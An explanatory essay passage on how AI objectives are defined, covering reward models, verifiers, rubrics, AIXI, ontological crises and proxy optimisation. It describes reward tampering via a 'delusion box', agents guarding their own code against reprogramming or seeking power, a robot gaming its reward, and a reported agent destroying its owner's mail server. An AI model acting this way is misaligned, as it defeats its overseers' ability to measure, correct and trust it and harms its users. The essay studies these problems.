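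A third possibility was that the debate would prove irrelevant. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined a phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011. He found the talk of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he thought the concepts might not apply to whatever people ended up building. Drexler (2019) similarly complained in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence usually assume a rational agent with a utility function, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers.

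Karnofsky later became much more worried about AI, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that experts had good reasons to be unconcerned, and that the tool–agent distinction was a strong candidate for one of them. He had since decided that no established field had the relevant expertise. This changed his view of the experts, but it doesn't settle whether the distinction was a good one.

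### Predicting the next word

Most of today's best-known AI systems are large language models, programs that continue a piece of text. Developers train them in several stages, which Lambert describes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026).

In the first stage, the model works through an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. At each point it gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. If it gave probability p to the one that actually came next, its penalty is

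loss = −ln p

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as low as possible.

This objective is exact, but it covers only text prediction. In Lambert's example of a large model at this stage, the model was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly supplied George W. Bush, but the text then drifted to the governor of Florida, a law about internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

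Developers then train the model on examples of requests paired with good answers. They use the same loss, but count it only for the answers. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, most of them written by other AI models. Somebody still has to decide what a good answer looks like, but that decision is made in choosing the examples and doesn't change the loss.

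### Scores from human choices

It is usually much easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers and ask them to choose. They use the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

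If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. If the person chooses the first answer, the reward model's loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If they choose the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

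Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. They usually maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how much the model's probabilities have changed during this stage. The penalty keeps the model from drifting too far in pursuit of a high score. Suppose a change in behaviour raises the average reward by 1 and the distance by 5. With β = 0.1 the total goes up by 0.5, so training favours the change. With β = 0.3 the total goes down by 0.5. Like the route planner's w, β is a number that somebody has to choose.

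Lambert says this method exists because nobody can write down a formula for what people want. As an example, he prints two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. There is no right answer, but a reward model would still score both. Its scores estimate what the people who compared the answers would choose, and those choices can depend on how the screen displays the answers or how many they have already judged.

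In 2012 the LessWrong author thought that a goal in natural language might need a breakthrough in philosophy. Reward models avoid this need because they can learn to imitate people's verdicts on thousands of examples, without anyone having to define "a helpful answer". The result is a well-defined objective, since it returns a definite number for any text. But it is only a proxy, as Lambert also calls it, and the concept of helpfulness remains as loosely defined as before.

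### Tests and proofs

For some tasks, developers don't need a reward model. If a question has a known answer, a short program can compare the model's answer with it and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to add up the prime numbers below 20, and the program checks whether its answer is 77. In another, the model has to write code that computes Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The program runs the code on three inputs and gives a reward of 1 if all three results are correct.

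The solution in Lambert's example passes the tests, but it is slow because it recalculates the earlier numbers again and again. At a billion steps a second, it would need more than 30,000 years to reach the hundredth number in the sequence. None of the tests measured speed, so it earned the same reward as a fast program would.

Developers who have an exact check therefore still have plenty to decide. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that verifying an answer "does not by itself determine what to reward or by how much", since developers may also care about style, consistency or length. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar problem with coding agents. It added a second score, from a model that judged the agents' work against written criteria, and used that score to select examples for further training. The agents did better on new tasks, but people still had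 to write most of the criteria.

Proof checkers are stricter than ordinary tests. A program such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but someone has to choose the statement to prove. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that this can also happen with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. A proof checker can confirm each result, but it can't determine which question was more interesting.

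### Written standards

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers increasingly use one AI model to grade another's answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. The rubric has ten criteria. It labels as hard rules both the requirement that the answer contain exactly five artefacts, which anybody can check by counting, and the requirement that it convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery".

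A program then combines the grader's marks into a single number. One set of instructions for science questions calls for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for good features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. If the program adds the weights, an answer that earns a 5 and a 3 but makes a mistake weighted −2 scores 6.

*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run of this kind. The grading cost about $12. The number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the average answer became a third shorter. These results probably overstate the improvement, because the authors tested ten versions of the model on those 81 questions and reported the best. Grades from a different AI model on a fresh set of answers also suggested an improvement, but the authors called that result inconclusive.

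The second grader matters because, in this method, part of the objective function is written in English. The optimiser receives a number, as the LessWrong author said it must. But the grading model's scoring is the only working definition of "a sense of intrigue", so changing the grader can change the objective even if nobody edits the rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes this as a strong dependency on the quality of the grader.

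AI companies also write much broader standards for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. In the original version of Anthropic's method, the constitution was a list of principles, and it affected training in two ways:

- A model wrote an answer, criticised it in the light of a principle (such as whether it encouraged violence) and rewrote it. The developers then trained the model on the rewritten answers.
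- A model read two answers and a principle and chose the better answer. The developers used these choices, in place of human ones, to train a reward model.

The numbers are therefore still the loss on a set of example answers and the scores from a reward model. No program computes how well the state of the world satisfies the constitution.

These documents are loosely worded on purpose. Alice, the engineer whose robot drove into lava, had a precise reward function, but it was meaningless for any terrain she had not thought of. A principle such as "don't encourage violence" can guide a reader with some common sense even in cases its writers never imagined. However, the writers don't know exactly what they have asked for until they see how a model applies it.

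AI readers also make different mistakes from human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but more biased. A tired person may misread a principle once, but a model that misreads it is likely to do so thousands of times, and training will reinforce the mistake.

Companies combine all these methods. In one popular recipe of 2026, developers train a separate specialist model for each of several skills, then train a final model to match the specialists' word probabilities. Among Chinese models, Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. The last stage has an exact objective, which is to minimise the difference between the final model's probabilities and the specialists'. But the specialists' probabilities depend on the rewards that trained them, so any vagueness in those rewards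 carries over to the final model.

### What happens to a request

After training, people tell the model what they want. Lambert's example is an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, the system picks one, and this repeats until the answer is complete, with no formula measuring how much it sounds like a pirate.

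An ordinary chatbot works very differently from Karnofsky's pseudocode. It has no separate step that turns a request into a scoring rule, and it doesn't score every possible answer and keep the best. It can reply to a request for "a pleasant drive" even though nobody has written h. The drive it suggests may be good, but nothing in the process ensures that it is the most pleasant one available.

Existing AI systems both maximise exact objectives and follow vague instructions, but mostly at different times. During training, developers optimise the model for an exact numerical objective. Users then give it loosely worded goals, which it follows without maximising anything in particular. The paperclip maximiser in the popular story does both at once, because it gets its goal in words and then searches for the best possible way to achieve it.

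The two aren't hard to combine on a small scale. Lambert describes best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers to the same request and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A developer could similarly ask a grading model which of a thousand plans best fits the user's words. The resulting program would have all six lines of Karnofsky's pseudocode, with a short list of plans in line 2 and the grading model's assessment in place of the scoring rule. The LessWrong author was right that such a program needs a function, but turning the phrase into one no longer seems to require a breakthrough in philosophy. It is much harder to tell how well that function would represent the user's wishes, especially for unusual plans.

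### Are machines better where success can be checked?

If exact objectives make optimisation easier, AI should be strongest where a program can check the result. The recent history of AI training partly supports this. Lambert credits rewarding models for output that passes answer checks and tests with dramatic improvements in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon made the method a priority.

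Progress on tasks without an exact check is harder to measure. Lambert reports that rubrics have meaningfully improved skills such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. But a higher rubric score may mean that the answers are better or only that they suit the grader, and the small experiment in *Autorubric* could not distinguish between the two.

A checker should help during training because its reward is hard to dispute. Lambert reports that developers may train a model on the same checkable problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas they usually train a reward model on its data only once.

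A checker also makes it worthwhile to try many times. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is over 99%, and a proof checker will find it. Without a checker, somebody has to look for about five correct proofs among 5,000 that may all look convincing.

But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's task had a good numerical measure of success, by which one model achieved 15% of the gain and another 2%. The models may have struggled because each measurement required an expensive experiment, while checking a proof needs only a computer. If so, the speed and cost of feedback mattered more than whether the objective was exact. The study by Kirgis and colleagues fits the original explanation better, since experts had to judge the quality of the research, but it covered only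 two questions.

Other things changed at the same time. Models trained with exact checks often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use more computation on each question. Lambert also cites evidence that this training became practical only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. Exact checks existed long before then, so the models' underlying ability must have mattered too.

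The choice of tasks also matters. A company that tries fifty famous conjectures and proves three has an incentive to announce only those three. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the same models the same budget for both kinds of task and publish all the results.

An exact check is not enough by itself. In 2011, Tallinn asked what a supposedly safe question-answering machine would do if given a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP. That question asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A computer could check a formal proof either way, but the problem has been open since the early 1970s.

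## Can "as many paperclips as possible" be written as a function?

A proof checker works because somebody has written down exactly what a valid proof is. Yudkowsky's formula for the paperclip maximiser looks just as exact. It adds up the seconds each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe. But a program can only use the formula if something gives it a list of paperclips and their lifetimes, and the part that makes this list is surprisingly hard to write.

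### What counts as a paperclip?

One could start by defining a paperclip as a steel wire 10 cm long and 1 mm thick, bent three times into the usual double loop. This excludes plastic clips and very large ones, which is fine if the machine's makers only want ordinary steel clips. But no real wire is exactly 10 cm long, so the definition needs tolerances, which matter much more for an optimiser than for a stationery company.

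A wire of that size weighs about 0.6 grams. Suppose the definition accepts a clip of any size as long as its proportions are right. A clip a tenth as long and a tenth as thick uses a thousandth of the steel, so the machine can make a thousand times as many. If it shrinks every dimension by a factor of a million, each wire is about four atoms thick, and the steel in one full-size clip makes 10¹⁸ clips, none of which could hold a sheet of paper.

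The makers could require that a clip be able to hold paper. They would then have to decide how many sheets it must hold and for how long, and how to exclude staples. They would also have to decide when a rusting clip stops being a clip, because the formula counts seconds. These decisions aren't difficult, and people who buy paperclips never have to make them because any box from the shop will do. But an optimiser searches for the object that meets the definition with the fewest resources, so the borderline cases determine what it builds.

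Defining a paperclip is tedious but manageable. Connecting the definition to the world is harder, because the machine can detect paperclips only through its inputs.

### A machine that maximises its inputs

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run exactly. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced the inputs it has received so far, and gives each one a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets about a thousand times the weight. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

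This description does not include paperclips. Somebody could attach a counter to a factory's production line and send the count to AIXI as its reward, but AIXI would then maximise the count it receives, which it could raise either by making paperclips or by tampering with the counter.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this problem by adding a "delusion box" to the agent's surroundings. The box lets the agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Suppose that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, that the agent thinks the box exists with probability p, and that it expects an average reward of r if the box exists and it does honest work instead. Using the box is worth at least p, because the box can always show a reward of 1. Honest work is worth at most

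p · r + (1 − p) · 1

because 1 is the most the agent could earn if there were no box. The agent therefore prefers the box once p is greater than 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent switches once it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it has to be 91% sure. A more successful worker needs more evidence, but as long as honest work earns less than the maximum, enough evidence will always persuade it.

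Ring and Orseau argued that two other agents would use the box too. An agent that has to reach a goal would show itself the observations that mark the goal as reached, and an agent that has to predict its inputs would feed itself something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it gains from inputs that it can't predict. They labelled these informal arguments "statements" to distinguish them from theorems.

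A machine that spends its time looking at a fake paperclip count may not be harmless. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent whose surroundings can change its code. In a simplified case, they found that the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact, because it would lose an excellent source of reward if anybody reprogrammed it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, similarly accept that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

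Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, which don't need a reward signal. This gives designers more freedom, but the functions still assign a number to the agent's history of actions and inputs. That history does not include paperclips the agent never observes.

### Counting clips in a model

People care about plenty of things that they aren't currently observing. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, who were out of sight when he was writing. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from his mental model of the house. Hibbard proposed that an AI should do something similar, in two steps:

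1. Work out the most probable model of the world, given everything the agent has done and observed.
2. Calculate utility from the state of the world according to that model.

If the agent is unsure about the state of the world, it takes an average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

where h is the agent's history, q is its model, and z is a possible history of the things in the model, including those it can't see. If the model gives a 90% chance that a warehouse holds 1,000 clips and a 10% chance that it is empty, the expected count is 900. The machine could hang a photograph of a full warehouse in front of its camera, but its model would predict no extra clips from doing so.

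Hibbard tested the idea on paper with a small world made of three on–off variables that usually step through a fixed cycle. At each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. If it doesn't, it can work out the hidden variable from what it saw one step earlier. There is a 63% chance of at least one error within 100 steps, so if the agent stops observing the real variables, its guesses eventually become little better than a coin toss. The agent therefore leaves its sensors alone, because tampering with them would lower its score.

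This is a good answer to the delusion box, but Hibbard showed only that it works in particular examples and did not prove it for a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep observing also depends on the world being unpredictable, because in a perfectly predictable world an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations. The answer also depends on the model being right. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the same proposal, points out that a wrong model can be a more urgent problem than self-delusion, as when somebody mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

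The proposal also needs a way to find paperclips in the model. The agent learns its model after its makers have written the utility function, so they can't refer to a variable called "paperclips". Hibbard suggested that the makers supply a specification, such as a description or some pictures, which a program would match to something in the model. His example is a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to identify both John Smith and his health. If nothing in the model matches, the agent has to keep learning or give up.

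In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a different approach for makers who can't settle on one definition. According to the LessWrong page *value learning*, the agent receives a pool of possible utility functions, gives each one a probability based on its experience so far, and averages over the pool.

Suppose a machine thinks there is a 70% chance that only steel clips count and a 30% chance that any material will do. With the same resources it can make 100 steel clips or 500 plastic ones:

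| Plan | Score if only steel counts (70%) | Score if any material counts (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steel clips | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 plastic clips | 0 | 500 | 150 |

The machine makes plastic clips, even though by its own estimate they are probably worthless. This might be a sensible gamble, but the choice depends on the units. If the second utility function counted clips in dozens, the steel plan would score 72.5 and the plastic plan 12.5. A utility function's unit is arbitrary, so somebody has to decide how to compare the functions in the pool. Under Dewey's proposal, the makers don't have to choose one definition in advance, but they still have to write the rule that turns the machine's experience into probabilities, which means saying what would count as evidence for each definition.

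### When the model changes

Even if the makers find paperclips in the machine's model, the model may change as the machine learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates temperature from the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all, so its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a system's account of what kinds of things exist.

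AI safety researchers often use a "diamond maximiser" instead of a paperclip maximiser to discuss this problem, because the amount of diamond seems to have an exact definition, the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them build a machine whose model represents each carbon atom as a basic object of type 6. They write a function that counts type-6 objects linked to exactly four others. The machine then runs experiments and finds evidence of atomic nuclei.

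If they built it with a model that can only describe worlds made of basic atoms, it has to explain the evidence in those terms. The simplest explanation might be that it is in a simulation run by an enormous computer made of basic atoms. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside the simulation, and it is hard to guess how it would do that.

Alternatively, the machine might be able to describe the new physics, but its utility function would find no type-6 objects there and return 0. Suppose the machine is almost certain of the new physics and gives the old physics a probability of one in a billion. A plan that would fill the solar system with real diamonds would score 0, while a plan that would produce ten atoms of diamond if the old physics were true would score ten billionths. The machine would choose the second plan based entirely on physics it considers almost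 certainly false, and its code would run without errors.

The programmers would presumably want the AI to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. But carbon nuclei also contain neutrons, usually six but sometimes seven or eight, and those with eight are radioactive. The programmers can't use physics to decide whether a radioactive diamond should count. People face similar questions about things they care about much more. Someone who had only ever met humans and rocks could easily say which were persons. After meeting a chimpanzee, they would have to decide what they valued about persons.

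One obvious reply is that chemists kept their concept of a diamond as a hard, sparkling crystal even as they learned about nuclei and changed their beliefs about what it was made of. A practical machine would probably work in a similar way, since it couldn't track every atom, and its concept of a diamond might survive a revolution in physics. This makes the story of the simulated universe much less likely. But somebody would still have to connect the utility function to that high-level concept and keep it connected. Even without new physics, a machine might reorganise its internal model just to save computing power, and a utility function defined in terms of objects of type 6 could then match nothing.

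De Blanc proposed a way to transfer a goal from an agent's old model of the world to a new one. Suppose an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. De Blanc's program looks for a translation between the two models that lets each reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, both about the effects of moving and about what the agent will see. The agent can then score a position in the new model by translating it into the old one and applying the old utility function.

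The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. It treated the new middle position as about half of each of the two old middle positions. This works well for de Blanc's goal. But if the goal had been to stand one step from the right-hand end, the same translation would have given a score of 1 to the corresponding new position and about 0.5 to the middle of the corridor, even though the original goal allowed no partial scores.

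De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model. He also noted that AIXI avoids ontological crises because its possible inputs stay the same whatever it learns about physics. But people who build a machine care about its effects on the world, and for them a reward signal is "only a proxy". A designer can keep the target fixed by defining it in terms of inputs, but the machine will then have a reason to fake them. Defining the target in terms of a model removes that reason, but the target may become undefined when the machine adopts a better model.

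### What do people's words refer to?

The same difficulty arises with human goals, because people have models of the world too. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* asks what an AI should do for somebody who wants ghosts to be happy, and who would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what it would mean to satisfy that wish.

*The Pointers Problem* argues that human values are about "latent variables", things that people infer instead of sensing directly, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. An AI designed to help someone could use that person's own model of the world, but its predictions would then contain the person's mistakes. If it used a better model, some of the things the person values might not appear in it.

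The AI also can't simply show people pictures of possible futures and ask which they prefer. In one of Wentworth's examples, people give a low score to futures in which they see mass graves on the news, but they don't notice massacres that the news hasn't covered. The AI therefore learns that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Watching what people do is not enough either. Someone may care about the happiness of a stranger whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their choices can't show that they care.

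Paperclips are a much easier case than ghosts. Wentworth observes that even an alien with a completely different model of the world could discover trees, because you can learn about one tree by examining another. The same should be true of paperclips, since factories make them in enormous batches. A capable machine could almost certainly work out which objects on Earth people call paperclips. But the pattern among existing paperclips doesn't determine whether a wire four atoms thick would count as one, and a maximiser would have to settle that question before it chose what to build.

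### A total that never settles

Even if the makers solve all these problems and the machine can count the paperclips in any world it can describe, it is still unsure which world it is in. It therefore has to compare the expected number of paperclips from each action, and that expected number may not exist.

Imagine that the machine has an endless list of hypotheses about what will happen if it takes some action. Hypothesis n has probability 2⁻ⁿ and predicts 3ⁿ paperclips. The first has a probability of 1/2 and predicts 3 clips, the second has a probability of 1/4 and predicts 9, and so on. The probabilities add up to 1, as they should. But hypothesis n adds

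2⁻ⁿ × 3ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ

to the expected number of clips. The running total is about 170 after ten hypotheses and 10,000 after twenty, and it grows without limit. If another action has the same list of hypotheses plus one guaranteed paperclip, its total grows without limit too. Yudkowsky's maximiser only has to say which of two actions will lead to more paperclips, and here the expected totals can't tell it.

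Agents like AIXI cannot avoid having such a strange list of hypotheses, as De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. The theorem applies to an agent that gives every computable hypothesis consistent with its evidence a probability above some positive function that a program could calculate. If the agent's utility function is also computable, its expected utilities converge to definite values if and only if the utility function is bounded, meaning that its values always stay between two fixed limits.

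The proof relies on short programs being able to produce extremely large numbers. As n increases, the largest number that any of the first n programs on a list produces before stopping repeatedly overtakes any function that a program could calculate. The probabilities can't shrink quickly enough to compensate, because a calculable function sets a lower limit on them. When each hypothesis's utility is multiplied by its probability, infinitely many hypotheses therefore add at least 1 to the sum, or subtract at least 1 if their utility is negative, so the sum never settles on a value.

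*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended this to agents that act repeatedly. If, for any level of utility, a program can find a string of inputs that guarantees the agent more than that, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. Both papers assume that utility depends on what the agent receives from its environment. De Blanc called this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the second paper. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of their families. The theorem doesn't cover a machine that counts clips in its model, but the example above shows that such a machine can have the same problem.

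*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a LessWrong post, questions whether any agent could have an unbounded utility function, since the universe is finite. A finite universe would solve the problem if the machine were certain of some maximum number of paperclips. But if the machine gives some probability to universes of every finite size, there is no largest count for it to consider.

De Blanc suggested that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function. In the example, suppose clips beyond the first 1,000 are worth nothing. The expected utility is then about 47, and the machine can compare plans again. If the limit is a million clips, the expected utility is about 630. Both versions are well defined, but someone has to choose the limit, and neither is quite the original goal of making as many paperclips as possible. De Blanc also suggested having the machine consider fewer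 hypotheses.

A real program would do that anyway, because it would run out of time. It would examine a limited number of hypotheses and use the total it had reached. In the example, the last and least likely hypothesis it examined would always supply at least a third of that total. So a paperclip maximiser could still make decisions despite the theorem, but they might depend mostly on the least likely hypothesis it had time to examine.

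Even a bounded utility function may not have a best plan. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. The agent can always earn more by acting one step later, but it earns nothing if it waits forever. Wyeth and Hutter avoid this problem by requiring utility functions to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a tiny difference. Yudkowsky's formula gives each second of a paperclip's existence the same value, whether it is today or in the distant future. In a universe that never ended, a machine following that formula might always do better by spending another century building factories before making its first paperclip.

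### Filling the gap

People who build working systems rarely wait for these problems to be solved. If a goal is vague, they replace it with a more definite one or leave the system to do so. There are at least four ways to do this.

The designers can choose a proxy that they know how to measure, such as the weight of finished clips that leave the factory. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns to do both by going round in circles. Its reward is well defined but doesn't measure exploration.

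The machine could maximise a sensor reading, such as the output of a camera or a counter. This needs no definition of a paperclip beyond whatever the counter registers. But it brings back the delusion box problem, since the machine can raise the reading without making any paperclips.

The makers could have a program learn the concept from examples, by collecting photographs of a million paperclips and training it to score how closely any object resembles them. Hibbard recommends statistical learning for human values too, because he thinks people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules. A learned concept can cover cases that no one thought to write down. But the program will also score objects unlike any in the photographs, such as clips a few atoms thick, and those scores may mean very little.

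A system that understands language can decide for itself what a request involves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an AI agent, asked to keep a secret by someone other than its owner, destroyed its own mail server when it could have asked that person to change their password. The agent's interpretation of "keep this secret" made no allowance for its owner's email, and it failed to realise that the owner would be unable to use the server either. *Agents of Chaos* attributes this to a lack of common sense, although the agent also faced a conflict between obeying its owner and protecting someone else's secret.

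A company might combine these methods by training a scoring program on examples, running it on pictures from a camera, and letting a language model decide which pictures to take. The phrase "as many paperclips as possible" would be the same whichever methods the company used, but the machine could be maximising the weight of steel, the number on a counter or the output of a scoring program.

### Can a machine maximise an ill-defined goal?

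The LessWrong author who criticised the paperclip maximiser in 2012 suspected that goals stated in ordinary language might have no formal definition. This suggests a reassuring argument that no machine will maximise paperclips, because an optimiser needs a function and nobody has written one for "as many paperclips as possible".

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar argument about human values, which it says are too complex, and too rarely made explicit, for anybody to express as a mathematical utility function. Living things evolved many separate ways of telling good from bad. These appeared at different times and respond to different situations, so the paper concludes that no single function could combine them into an overall value. If this is right, nobody will ever write down the correct function for human welfare, and no machine could strictly maximise human welfare.

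The conclusion is only partly reassuring, because it rules out only a machine that maximises the goal its makers had in mind. A machine could still maximise whatever they used in place of that goal, since a proxy, a sensor reading or a learned score is a function. Its makers might still call it a paperclip maximiser, and might not notice the difference until it started to make something else.

It would be very difficult to build a machine that maximised paperclips specifically, because its makers would have to get many decisions about size, physics and probability right. It is much easier to build one that maximises something. The paperclip story applies to either machine, since one that covered the Earth in tiny bent wires would be just as dangerous if the wires didn't meet its makers' definition of a paperclip.

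This reply shows that vagueness doesn't prevent maximisation, but not that vague goals lead to it. An agent that interprets a request and then takes the first action that looks reasonable isn't maximising anything, even if its interpretation is precise. A precise interpretation also need not be dangerous. "As many paperclips as possible" could mean a bounded number of ordinary steel clips made in one factory by the end of the year, which may well be what most factory owners would have meant.

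## Why would an error in the objective matter more as the optimiser gets stronger?

A machine can maximise only a definite function, and the people who write or train that function will probably leave something out. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) quotes Stuart Russell's description of the usual result. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

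### A missing term

Suppose people care about two things, a and b, and have 100 units of some resource to divide between them. The value of a division is

V = ln a + ln b, with a + b = 100

The logarithms mean that each extra unit of either thing matters less than the one before. The machine's objective is only ln a.

| a | b | Machine's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.30 | 6.80 |
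| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | about 0 |

If the machine starts with 10 units in a, its score and people's value rise together until the split is even. A weak optimiser might run out of time or fail to find further improvements near that point, and its owners would be pleased with it. The machine's formula is the same in every row of the table, but a stronger optimiser keeps going because each further move still raises its score. The step from 99 to 99.99 raises the score by only 0.01 and lowers people's value by 4.6. By then, moving a little more from b to a lowers people's value by about 10,000 times as much as it raises the score.

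A goal that sounds limited can have the same problem. Soares gives the example of the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in *Fantasia*. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and acts to maximise its expected score. Even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can still gain up to 0.001 by fetching more water in case there is a leak, and its objective subtracts nothing for flooding the floor.

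### When does an omission become costly?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned Russell's point into a theorem. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The machine's objective rises with every attribute it includes but omits at least one.

They first show that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. This would increase its score, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

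That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value of something may be perfectly tolerable. The main theorem therefore has two conditions:

- For any level of value, the feasible states that are worth at least that much to people form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

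If both conditions hold, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes people's value down to any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. If the first condition fails, a machine could pursue at least one incomplete objective to the limit while people's value kept returning to a decent level.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if value and resource use are both sums over the separate attributes, the resources each attribute uses keep rising at some minimum rate as it increases, and the value people get per unit of resource shrinks towards zero.

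Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four scores, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no score can fall below zero. As the optimiser shifts resources evenly to revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that overall value eventually fell for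 every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the theorem doesn't quite capture why proxies fail. In one of Neth's examples, people value the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness (x) at about 4.25 and beauty (y) at zero. People lose if the world started with 3 of each, because their total falls from 6 to 4.25, but they gain slightly if it started with 2 of each. The theorem's first condition holds in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the machine will do harm. In this case the damage stops because beauty can't go below zero.

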